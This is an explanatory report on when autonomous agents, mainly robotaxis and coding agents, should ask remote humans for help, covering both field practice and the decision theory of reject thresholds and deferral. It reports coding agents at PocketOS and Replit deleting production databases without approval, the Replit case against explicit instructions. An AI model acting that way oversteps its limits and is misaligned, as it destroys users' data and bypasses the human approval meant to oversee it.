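# How AI agents should decide when to escalate to a remote human

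## What it means for an agent to ask a remote human

An agent escalates when it asks a human to provide information, make a decision or take control before it continues. This report covers agents that work with nobody beside them, such as a robotaxi (a taxi without a driver) or a program that edits a company's code overnight. When such an agent meets a case it may get wrong, it can act anyway, ask a remote human, or stop in a way that does little harm. Every such agent has an escalation threshold, even if its designers never wrote the number down. When the estimated probability of being right is below this threshold, the agent asks instead of acting. Most of the field evidence comes from robotaxis because they form the largest fleets of machines that ask remote humans for help.

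### One request, step by step

*Fleet response*, Waymo's 2024 account of how its cars get help, describes a robotaxi that comes to roadworks where the crew has set out traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive it without a human driver, detects the cones but cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends a question to a remote operator. The operator views live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the sensors have detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers which lane is closed. In harder cases, the operator requests a particular lane or proposes a path for the car.

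The ADS keeps sensing and driving while it waits. Often the problem goes away because a truck moves off or the car gets a better view, and Waymo states that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without assistance. Sometimes no answer comes. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, was one of seven companies that answered questions from US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

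Even when an answer arrives, it may be out of date. *Smart Choices* (2023), from Motional, another robotaxi company, describes an operator who needs only seconds to draw a path on the screen, but a pedestrian may step off the kerb in that time. The car therefore checks the suggestion against the current scene and may refuse or delay it. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the operator proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

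### Act, ask or stop

Companies combine the three options differently. A Motional car that cannot decide how to proceed stops first and then asks, usually proposing a plan for the operator to approve. It may need permission rather than help with perception, for example when the only way forward crosses a lane divider, which its programming forbids. A Waymo car may send a question as a redundancy even when its ADS can confidently proceed, and keep driving. The first kind of request stops the car in traffic, while the second takes perhaps a few seconds of somebody's attention, so request counts from the two companies are hard to compare.

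A safe fallback is what the agent does if the human doesn't answer. For a vehicle, it usually ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Most of the technical terms for stopping, including this one, come from SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels.

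Stopping can itself be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches roadworks, calls an operator, and loses the connection halfway through the site. The operator can no longer control the car, and its automated driving system cannot be relied on to stop safely because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. Under their assumptions, this fallback was unsafe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose permitting operation, with or without remote help, only where the vehicle can still carry out a risk-minimising manoeuvre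 by itself. The fallback must therefore work wherever the operator's answer takes the car, as well as where the car asks for help.

Software agents face the same choice, but the consequences differ. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the small company PocketOS, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent was working in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when a credential failed to match. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) recounts that the agent looked for a fix instead of stopping to ask, and found an access token in an unrelated file. By Crane's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Stopping to ask would probably have caused Crane a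 short delay.

Users can partly control when a coding agent asks for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lets users require permission before particular actions, though Fortune (2026) reports that some programmers let the agent decide more on its own, partly to save time. Telling an agent to ask is a weaker safeguard than blocking the action until someone approves it. Nolan (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

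### Why a remote human is different

A driving instructor in the passenger seat has been watching the road, feels the car brake and hears the siren behind, while a remote operator starts with a screen. The operator's awareness of the situation rests mainly on vision, according to Wolf and Diermeyer's *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025). *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of interfaces for remote operators, reports that speed, acceleration and the slope of the road are very hard to judge from a distance. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of guiding cars through roadworks, adds that remote operators lose sound and physical sensation.

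Asking a remote human also adds delay, most of which has little to do with the network. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Finding a free operator, reading the scene and entering an answer take longer, and Waymo told Markey that the whole exchange averages "a matter of seconds". Markey had also asked for the worst case, which could be much longer than the average, but Waymo did not give one.

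The operator also has not been following the case before the request arrives. Waymo's operators do not watch particular cars; each takes a request, answers it and returns to a common pool. The safety engineer Philip Koopman doubts that anyone starting without context can do much once a situation has turned dangerous. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) allows that ten seconds may be enough for a mentally ready driver on an empty highway, but suggests 45 seconds or a minute when the trouble is already unfolding, and longer for some remote drivers. These are estimates, not measurements, but they fit Waymo's design, which does not use remote requests for real-time collision avoidance. Escalation can help an agent that detects its difficulty early or has already brought itself to a stable state, but it is a poor way to avert a crash two seconds away.

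A remote operator serves many agents at once, so even an easy question takes up time that another agent may need. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty for some 3,000 vehicles. Earlier research left open how many vehicles one person can manage and how much is lost by switching attention between them, and *Introducing ROADS* takes up both as open questions.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

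J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to drive. Remote driving means that the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a test: the human is assisting if the ADS uses their input only in sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators.

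The operator's equipment does not determine whether they are assisting a car or driving it. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator who uses a steering wheel as if to drive over it. If the car treats this input as confirmation that the way is clear and then drives itself, the operator is still only assisting. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists four forms of assistance: modifying what the vehicle perceives, planning a path together with it, guiding it by waypoints, and guiding it along a trajectory.

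Most of the companies that answered Markey ruled out remote driving. Tesla allows it as a last resort, but an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot go above 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, and said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Definitions of remote driving also vary. BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes even monitoring a vehicle from beyond line of sight, if the person is watching in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions.

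Koopman thinks the industry draws the line between assisting and driving in its own favour. In San Francisco, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a mishap with a crossing vehicle followed, but no one was seriously injured. Koopman argues that whoever decides to run a red light is in some sense the driver. Shi and colleagues classify by information flow, not blame, so the example doesn't contradict their test, but they accept much of his practical point. If an assistant tells a car that an area is drivable, the car may ignore an object it has detected. Its collision avoidance is then no longer reliable, so they want continuous human monitoring in such cases.

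The companies' main reassurance is that the car can reject bad advice. This protects against errors the car can detect, as with the cyclist. The protection is weakest on the question the car asked, because the car could not settle that question alone.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent over-escalates when it asks for help but acting on its own would have been better. Suppose the car in the shadow example stops and waits, and the operator tells it to drive on. The passengers lose a minute, a queue forms behind, and an operator is busy when another car calls. An agent under-escalates when it acts but should have asked. Koopman's example is a robotaxi that drives into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings around it are too unlike those in its training data. He says this has happened to two companies.

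A single case seldom proves an error, though. Even if the operator replies "go ahead", the question may have been justified given the information the agent had, and judging that usually takes many similar cases. A failure to ask can also come from a poor estimate of confidence rather than a threshold set too low. A car that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 99 per cent will drive into the concrete under almost any sensible threshold.

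There is some dispute over whether asking for help too often is as serious as failing to ask, and even Koopman's own statements differ. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, he said that frequent calls for assistance might raise costs but were not a safety problem, and that the danger was a car that fails to call and is "driving confused without realizing it". In his own essay, he adds that dozens or hundreds of cars waiting for help during a power cut or an earthquake could block emergency crews. The second view seems better for any large fleet, because a thousand simultaneous requests can close streets even if a single needless one is only a nuisance.

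Software makers also try to avoid both errors. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic faults a model that checks in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks, and one that takes actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

### What the evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical theory to calculate where the threshold for asking should lie, but someone must first choose how much weight to give a mistake, a question and a delay, which the theory doesn't determine. In experiments on models, researchers can count both needless questions and failures to ask when needed, because they know the right answer to every test case, but those cases may not resemble the ones the agent will meet at work.

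Experiments on human operators measure speed, accuracy and workload under controlled conditions, which are often much less demanding than a control room. In Wolf and Diermeyer's online study, 36 people guided a car along about 50 metres of street by clicking on photographs. Such a study can show that a screen is confusing, but it reveals little about how an operator would handle the fourth urgent request of a night shift.

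Observing systems in use provides evidence about real requests, but companies largely control what outsiders can see. Waymo and May Mobility, another robotaxi operator, both told Markey that how often they make such requests was confidential. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. Without the totals, outsiders can't tell how far its cars' need for help has fallen.

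Regulators' records can cover several companies under one definition, which allows comparisons that company statements do not, but they miss whatever the definition excludes. Incident reports give the finest detail, sometimes second by second. They can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how common it is. They also heavily overrepresent under-escalation, because a car that asks for help unnecessarily rarely causes damage that would be investigated.

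## Theory: where the threshold lies when a human is always available

The simplest theory of escalation assumes that a human is always free, answers at once, is always right and costs the same each time. Real operators can be busy, slow or wrong, but the simple case shows how the threshold depends on the cost of asking, the cost of a mistake and how well the agent knows its own accuracy.

### The basic rule

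Let p be the probability that the agent is right about the case in front of it, E the cost of an error, and Q the cost of a question, meaning the human's time and effort. An agent that acts will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Asking costs Q. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × E > Q

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − Q/E.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If the loss from an error is 200 and the loss from a question is 10, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 95 per cent. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should ask, because acting would lose 20 on average, more than the 10 lost by asking. At 98 per cent it should act, because acting would lose only 4 on average. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 75 per cent when the loss from an error is four times the loss from a question, and 99.9 per cent when it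 is a thousand times.

The rule is much older than AI agents. C. K. Chow worked on it in the 1950s for character-recognition machines. His best-known paper on the subject, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for refusing to classify a pattern and gives a general relation between the error rate and the refusal rate. Engineers call such refusal the reject option. The refused patterns usually go to a more sophisticated procedure, such as sorting by hand, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto explain in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000).

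A more general form of Chow's rule allows for mistakes of different sizes. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the machine calculates the expected loss of its best available answer and refuses if that exceeds the loss assigned to refusing. Suppose a car is 97 per cent sure that a lane is open. If being wrong would mean a detour, with a loss of 20, the expected loss is 0.6 and the car should drive on. If being wrong would mean hitting a road worker, with a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 300 and the car should ask. So a single confidence threshold works only for cases where mistakes cause similar losses.

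The agent doesn't need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80 per cent threshold, where whether the true probability is above 88 or above 96 per cent makes no difference to the decision. A developer can therefore concentrate on getting the probabilities right near the threshold.

### What biased confidence costs

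DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, restate the rule for agents that run on language models. They prove that, if the agent's confidence is accurate, 1 − Q/E is a threshold that minimises expected cost. It is the only one if there are cases at every level of confidence. If no case falls between 90 and 95 per cent, for example, every threshold in that gap gives the same expected cost. Their second theorem is that if an agent uses the right threshold but overestimates or underestimates its accuracy by a constant amount, its expected cost rises with the size of the error.

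The proof converts the bias into a shift of the threshold. An agent that overrates itself by 3 percentage points believes it has reached 95 per cent when it has really reached 92, so it acts on everything above 92. At 92, acting costs 16 on average and asking costs 10, so the agent wastes 6. An agent that underrates itself by 3 points keeps asking until it is really at 98 per cent, where acting would cost only 4, so it also wastes 6.

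Close to the threshold, then, over-escalation and under-escalation are equally wasteful, and the waste is small. The waste on a single case is E times its distance from the threshold. If cases are spread evenly over that range, doubling the bias doubles both the number of misjudged cases and the average waste on each, so the total waste roughly quadruples.

Far from the threshold, a needless question wastes at most the 10 it costs to ask, while acting on a case the agent is certain to get wrong wastes 190. But when the threshold is as high as 95 per cent, an agent that underrates its chance of being right by more than 5 points will ask about every case, even those it is certain to get right, so the company automates nothing.

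### Coverage and risk

The rule so far applies to one case at a time, but a developer usually has to judge a policy over thousands of cases. Selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases it is confident about and abstains on the rest, provides two measures for this. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage as the share of cases the model decides itself, and risk as its average loss on those cases. Later authors call the second measure selective risk. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the model tends to be more confident on cases where its loss is lower. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

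Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured such curves for networks that classify photographs in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, their network got about 6.5 per cent wrong when it answered every time. The error rate on the pictures it answered fell to 1.5 per cent when it answered only the 85 per cent it was most confident about, and to 0.9 per cent when it answered only the top 79 per cent.

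An invented example shows how to choose a point on the curve. An agent faces 1,000 decisions. Each error costs 200 and each question costs 10. The agent's developer is considering three thresholds.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Questions | Errors | Cost of questions | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 50 | 19 | 500 | 3,800 | 4,300 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 200 | 4 | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 |
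| 60% | 0.4% | 400 | 2.4 | 4,000 | 480 | 4,480 |

The boldest and the most cautious policies cost nearly the same, and each costs over 50 per cent more than the policy in between. Asking about everything would cost 10,000.

Which of two policies costs less depends on the cases they handle differently. Lowering coverage from 95 to 80 per cent sends another 150 cases to the human. The extra questions cost 1,500 and prevent 15 errors that would have cost 3,000. The agent would have got 10 per cent of those cases wrong, twice the 5 per cent error rate at which asking breaks even. Lowering coverage further to 60 per cent sends another 200 cases, but the agent would have got only 0.8 per cent of them wrong, so the extra questions cost 2,000 and save only 320 in errors. In general, the agent should keep lowering its coverage until the error rate among the next cases it would hand over falls to Q/E.

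Average error rates can hide this. At 95 per cent coverage the agent's average error rate is 2 per cent, well under 5, yet it is acting on a large group of cases that it should hand over. Geifman and El-Yaniv's figures show the same pattern. At 85 per cent coverage their network is wrong only 1.5 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about 9 per cent of the time on the cases added as coverage rises from 79 to 85 per cent. At the costs in the example, the network should hand over those cases too.

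### When nobody knows the cost of an error

The basic rule needs a figure for E, and often nobody has one. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting such costs for a system that disengages a car's autopilot. They instead start from a target error rate and look for the highest coverage that meets it. A manager with a fixed number of operators could instead fix the coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues prove that, when the probabilities are known, both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's costs. The agent ranks cases by expected loss and hands over those beyond a cut-off, though cases exactly at the cut-off may need a random draw. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also avoids specifying costs, by setting two limits on rejection rates.

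Setting a target for selective risk or coverage still implies a decision about costs. In the example, a developer who sets a target of 2 per cent selective risk will choose 95 per cent coverage. The agent will then skip 150 questions that would each have prevented 0.1 errors on average, which makes sense only if an error costs less than 100. A developer who insists on 60 per cent coverage accepts a cost of 2,000 to prevent 1.6 errors, which makes sense only if an error costs more than 1,250.

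Of the three policies, 80 per cent coverage is the cheapest for any error cost between 100 and 1,250, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact cost of an error. One who is sure only that an error costs between 20 and 100 times as much as a question can still choose correctly. This calculation is worth doing before arguing over the exact figure.

### Calibration and ranking

An agent's confidence can be good in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if, for example, the agent is right in 95 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 95 per cent. It ranks cases well if it is higher for the cases the agent is more likely to get right.

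An agent can correctly rank cases by how likely it is to be right and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose it reports 99, 97 and 96 per cent confidence on three kinds of case, but is right on 96, 90 and 80 per cent of them. The ranking is correct, but with a threshold of 95 per cent the agent acts on all three kinds when it should act only on the first. The developer can easily fix this by raising the threshold to 98 per cent, or by replacing each score with the actual accuracy, so that 97 becomes 90.

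The opposite fault, confidence that is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases, is harder to fix. An agent that reports 93 per cent every time, and is right 93 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but it must ask about every case, at a cost of 10 each. Another agent with the same overall accuracy might separate the cases into a half it always gets right and a half it gets right 86 per cent of the time. It would act on the first half and ask about the second, at an average cost of 5.

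Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real models fall short of perfect ranking. A model that is right on 90 per cent of cases could answer 90 per cent of them without error if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. They trace the shortfall to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, too little data, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changed conditions. Many common recalibration methods change the confidence scores but not their order, so at any given coverage the model answers the same cases as before.

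Their experiments mostly support this. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, reorders few cases, if any. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of pictures with a hundred classes, it clearly improved calibration but barely changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder cases, reduced the shortfall most. Geifman and El-Yaniv had already found that the choice of score can make a large difference. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ranking by the network's highest output gave 10 per cent errors at 60 per cent coverage, while ranking by how much the answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off gave more than 20 per cent.

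A single correction may also fail if the agent is overconfident about some kinds of case and underconfident about others. Fumera and colleagues show that no single threshold is best in this situation, and propose a separate one for each class. They tested this on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five kinds of ground cover such as carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rates. However, they chose the thresholds using the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. The idea still seems sound for a robotaxi that is overconfident at roadworks and underconfident behind parked lorries, as long as it has enough examples of each situation.

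### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who doesn't trust the agent's stated confidence can set the threshold by experiment. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a procedure that needs only a trained model, a target error rate and a set of labelled cases kept out of training. It goes as follows:

1. Sort the held-out cases by the model's confidence.
2. Pick a candidate threshold and count the errors above it.
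3. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. If that figure is below the target, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one.

Every extra try is another chance of a lucky result, so the procedure requires stronger evidence at each one. With a 2 per cent target on CIFAR-10, the chosen threshold gave an error rate of 1.5 per cent on new pictures. On ImageNet, the procedure guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 per cent with a probability of 99.9 per cent, at almost 60 per cent coverage. This was an easier version of the task, in which the network makes five guesses and only one has to be right.

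The amount of data needed rises quickly as the target error rate falls. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the model makes no errors above it, the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ, where n is the number of cases, b is the error rate that the developer can rule out, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong about it. Ruling out an error rate of 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 600 cases without an error. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000.

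Conformal prediction is a related method that gives the agent a set of possible answers instead of a single score. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies it to a robot that checks its plans with a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The developers collect example tasks, mark the correct options, and use the model's confidence in those options to calculate a cut-off. On a new task, the set contains every option with confidence above the cut-off, and it includes the correct one with a probability the developers choose in advance, say 95 per cent. If several options remain, the robot can ask its user about all of them.

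*ENCP* (2026) uses the size of such sets to decide when a simulated robot, following written directions through a building, should ask the way. Without help, the robot reached its goal in 71.2 per cent of attempts. Asking whenever the set held more than 15 actions raised the success rate to 76.9 per cent, with an ask rate of 6.4 per cent. Lowering the limit to 8 actions raised the success rate to 91.1 per cent and the ask rate to 32.3 per cent. Asking whenever the set held more than one action raised them to 98.8 and 68.7 per cent. This last change added 36 points to the ask rate but fewer than 8 to the success rate. The simulated helper never made a mistake, so these figures are close to the best that such a policy could achieve.

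The conformal guarantee means that the set contains the correct answer 95 per cent of the time across all cases, including those where the agent asks. Accuracy can be lower in the cases where the agent acts. If it acts on 60 per cent of cases and those include all the misses, its error rate there is 5/60, or about 8 per cent. A bound on selective risk is usually more useful for deciding when to ask, because it limits the error rate when the agent acts.

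Agents that take many steps need a guarantee for the whole job, because an early mistake can ruin the rest. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) test a grid of candidate settings on complete tasks. They keep only the settings that pass two statistical tests, one for a minimum success rate and one for a maximum rate of handing steps to a larger model. If no setting passes, their agent does every step itself. They call this default conservative, and it does protect the budget, but an agent that could injure someone needs the opposite default of handing over every step.

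All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. When conditions change, the guaranteed error rate no longer holds, and the procedure gives no warning. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on a cancer-detection task with images from a different hospital. As the corruption became more severe, the models moved further from the ideal curve and became confidently wrong. A higher threshold is little help when a model is confidently wrong, as with the robotaxi that drove into wet concrete.

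### Knowing when to stop trying

An agent that writes software or plans a route can work for a while, see how things are going, and then decide whether to ask for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice of when to ask as an optimal-stopping problem, which means finding the best moment to stop gathering evidence and commit. At each step the agent updates its estimate of the probability that it will finish the job correctly, then either continues or hands the job over to a human permanently.

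The simplest version compares handing over now with finishing alone. Let s be the probability that the helper gets it right, n the number of steps left and k the cost of each. Handing over costs Q + (1 − s) × E, and finishing costs n × k + (1 − p) × E. The agent should hand over when

p < s − Q/E + (n × k)/E.

If the helper is perfect and steps use no resources, this reduces to the basic rule. The threshold is lower when the helper is less reliable and higher when many resource-intensive steps remain.

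This comparison leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. Another step does not, on average, make the agent more confident, but it may reveal whether the job is going well, which can change the decision. Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where there is nothing left to wait for. At each earlier step, he compares the loss from handing over with the expected loss from continuing and making the best choices afterwards. He proves that if each step gives independent evidence, the best policy is still a threshold, though it may change from step to step.

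In his simulation, waiting before handing over makes a large difference. The agent works for up to 40 steps and succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone, while the helper succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for a step. The simple comparison sets the first threshold at 83 per cent, so the agent hands over 62 per cent of jobs after a single step. Under the best policy, it keeps working unless its chance of success falls below a few per cent, and applies a threshold of 75 per cent only at the end. This reduces handovers from 68 to 40 per cent of jobs and raises the share of correct final answers from 93.4 to 96.0 per cent. When the penalty for each step is ten times as large, the agent should hand over almost at once.

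In the model, only the final answer can cause harm, so carrying on is never dangerous in itself. This assumption is reasonable for an agent drafting code for somebody to test, but it would be a bad one for the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in the middle of a routine task. If a single step can do lasting damage, the agent needs to apply the basic rule to that step, however well the job as a whole is going.

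Shaikh's main result bounds the excess cost caused by a poor estimate of p. At the threshold of the simple comparison, the average excess cost per decision is at most E times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate its evidence would allow. A wrong estimate does harm only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the best estimate. The best estimate is then no further from the threshold than from the agent's estimate, and each unit of distance from the threshold adds E to the cost. With an error cost of 200 and an average gap of 5 percentage points, the excess is at most 10, the cost of one question. At other thresholds the bound needs an extra term.

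He concludes that developers should improve calibration before they work on cleverer rules for handing over. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration did little for selective prediction, but they fix the coverage, so only the order of the cases affects their result. The stated probabilities also matter in Shaikh's analysis because he sets the threshold from the costs. His gap includes poor ranking as well as miscalibration. The agent that reports 93 per cent every time has no calibration error in the usual sense, but it has a large gap if its evidence could have told the easy cases from the hard ones. He therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which penalises both miscalibration and poor ranking.

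Confident mistakes do the most damage. When Shaikh made 30 per cent of the simulated failures look exactly like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent and the agent asked for help less often. An agent that starts asking for help less often may therefore be getting worse at recognising its own failures.

In both Shaikh's work and Farzaneh and Simeone's, the helper is a stronger model, not a person. The mathematics would apply to either, but a model can read the record of a half-finished job almost immediately, while a person probably needs longer the further the job has gone. Waiting to ask would therefore take more of a person's time. The theory also assumes that the helper is equally reliable on every job. When Shaikh tried a simplified version with two code-writing models, the stronger one solved 81 per cent of all tasks but only 56 per cent of those that the weaker one had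 failed. An agent that asks only about hard cases should therefore expect the helper to succeed less often than its average.

### When an error cannot be undone

In the basic rule, an irreversible error has a very large E. If losing a company's only database costs 1,000,000 and a question still costs 10, the threshold is 99.999 per cent. No one can check an agent's confidence to that precision, so in practice the agent should ask every time. By the formula above, it would take about 300,000 deletions without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent is wrong less than once in 100,000.

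Demanding no errors can be even more restrictive. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the case in which some perfect rule exists and the learner must find it from examples. If the number of candidate rules is limited, the learner can avoid errors by answering only when every rule that fits the examples gives the same answer. This strategy uses no confidence threshold, and they prove that no other error-free strategy answers more cases. If the number of candidates is unlimited, the learner must sometimes refuse every case, even when the rules are as simple as straight lines separating two groups of points.

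The high threshold applies only to the dangerous action, so the same agent can take other actions with less confidence. If somebody can undo a mistaken file rename for 20, the threshold for renaming is only 50 per cent. A company can also lower the threshold for the dangerous action by reducing the cost of a mistake. With a separate backup that the agent cannot reach, deleting the database by mistake might cost 500 instead of 1,000,000. The threshold then falls to 98 per cent, which about 150 error-free test cases are enough to check.

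## Theory: what changes when the human is busy, slow or wrong

Real operators misread scenes, take time to answer and have other agents to help. This makes asking less worthwhile, so the escalation threshold should be lower. How much lower depends on how often the human is right about the cases the agent hands over and on how many other agents are waiting.

### A human who makes mistakes

Shaikh's rule for handing over a job already allows for a fallible helper. Let h be the probability that the human gets the case right, and let Q now include the cost of delay as well as the human's time. For a single decision, with an error that costs E whoever makes it, the agent should ask when

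p < h − Q/E.

If an error costs 200, a question costs 10 and the human is always right, an agent should act without asking only when it is at least 95 per cent sure. That threshold falls to 92 per cent if the human is right 97 per cent of the time. An agent that is 93 per cent sure should therefore act, because acting costs 14 on average and asking costs 16 (10 for the question and 6 for the human's mistakes).

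h must be measured on the hard cases that the agent escalates. If operators are right about 97 per cent of all street scenes but only 90 per cent of the hard ones that a car escalates, the threshold is 85 per cent. A company that tests its operators on ordinary scenes will set the threshold too high.

A human who is often wrong can still be worth asking if the mistakes are predictable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. An agent can learn this bias and subtract it from each forecast. While it is still learning, though, the corrected forecasts are poor, and the agent may stop requesting them too soon. To account for this, their algorithm bounds how much of the loss could come from the unfinished correction. On four test streams, its total loss, including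 query fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the answers unchanged. All four streams involved predicting quantities, where a steady bias is easier to remove than in yes-or-no answers, such as whether a lane is open.

### Learning to defer

The human's accuracy also varies from case to case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a skin cancer detection model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, the model would pass these cases to a doctor because its confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide them itself. The model should also hand over cases where its confidence is fairly high if the doctor is unusually good at them.

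Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer, which trains a system to hand over a case when the particular human is likely to do better, rather than simply when the system is unsure. Training minimises the total loss, counting the model's loss on cases the model decides and the human's loss on cases the human decides. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case.

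*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if questions carry no penalty, the way to make the fewest errors is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. The paper also allows a fixed penalty for each question, which gives the formula above, with a separate h for every case. Its training method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training always rewards the true answer, and also rewards "defer" if the human's recorded answer was right.

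Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a model that can only separate classes with a straight line. The human makes no mistakes on the larger group. A model trained to fit both groups may fit neither, but if the human handles the larger group, the model only has to fit the smaller one.

This specialisation is a weakness when the human is busy. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against joint training for real systems because the model will be worst at the cases it is trained to hand over. A robotaxi trained to leave police hand signals to remote operators would handle them badly if nobody answered. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the argument seems decisive for any agent that must sometimes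 manage alone.

Their system trains its parts separately. One model estimates the probability that the machine is right, another estimates the probability that each team member is right, and a third component assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Without these limits, the team's best member would get every case. Managers can change the limits from day to day without retraining the system. In tests on financial fraud alerts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average compared with other methods. The nine fraud analysts in these tests were simulated, because there are hardly any large public records of several people judging the same cases.

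An agent that applies a penalty for each question also needs a realistic estimate of h, the probability that the human is right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that Mozannar and Sontag's method does not reliably provide one. They trained it on small pictures with a simulated human who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and 20 per cent on the other five. On 39.4 per cent of the test pictures, the estimated probability that the human was right was above 1. Even after they capped these values at 1, the estimates were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Their alternative treats whether the human will be right as a separate yes-or-no question, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. It reduced the average error to 3.0 points.

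The original method can still choose well between model and human, since that only requires knowing which is more likely to be right. Once the agent subtracts a penalty for asking, it also needs to know how much more likely. In the running example that penalty is 5 percentage points, less than the 7.6-point average error.

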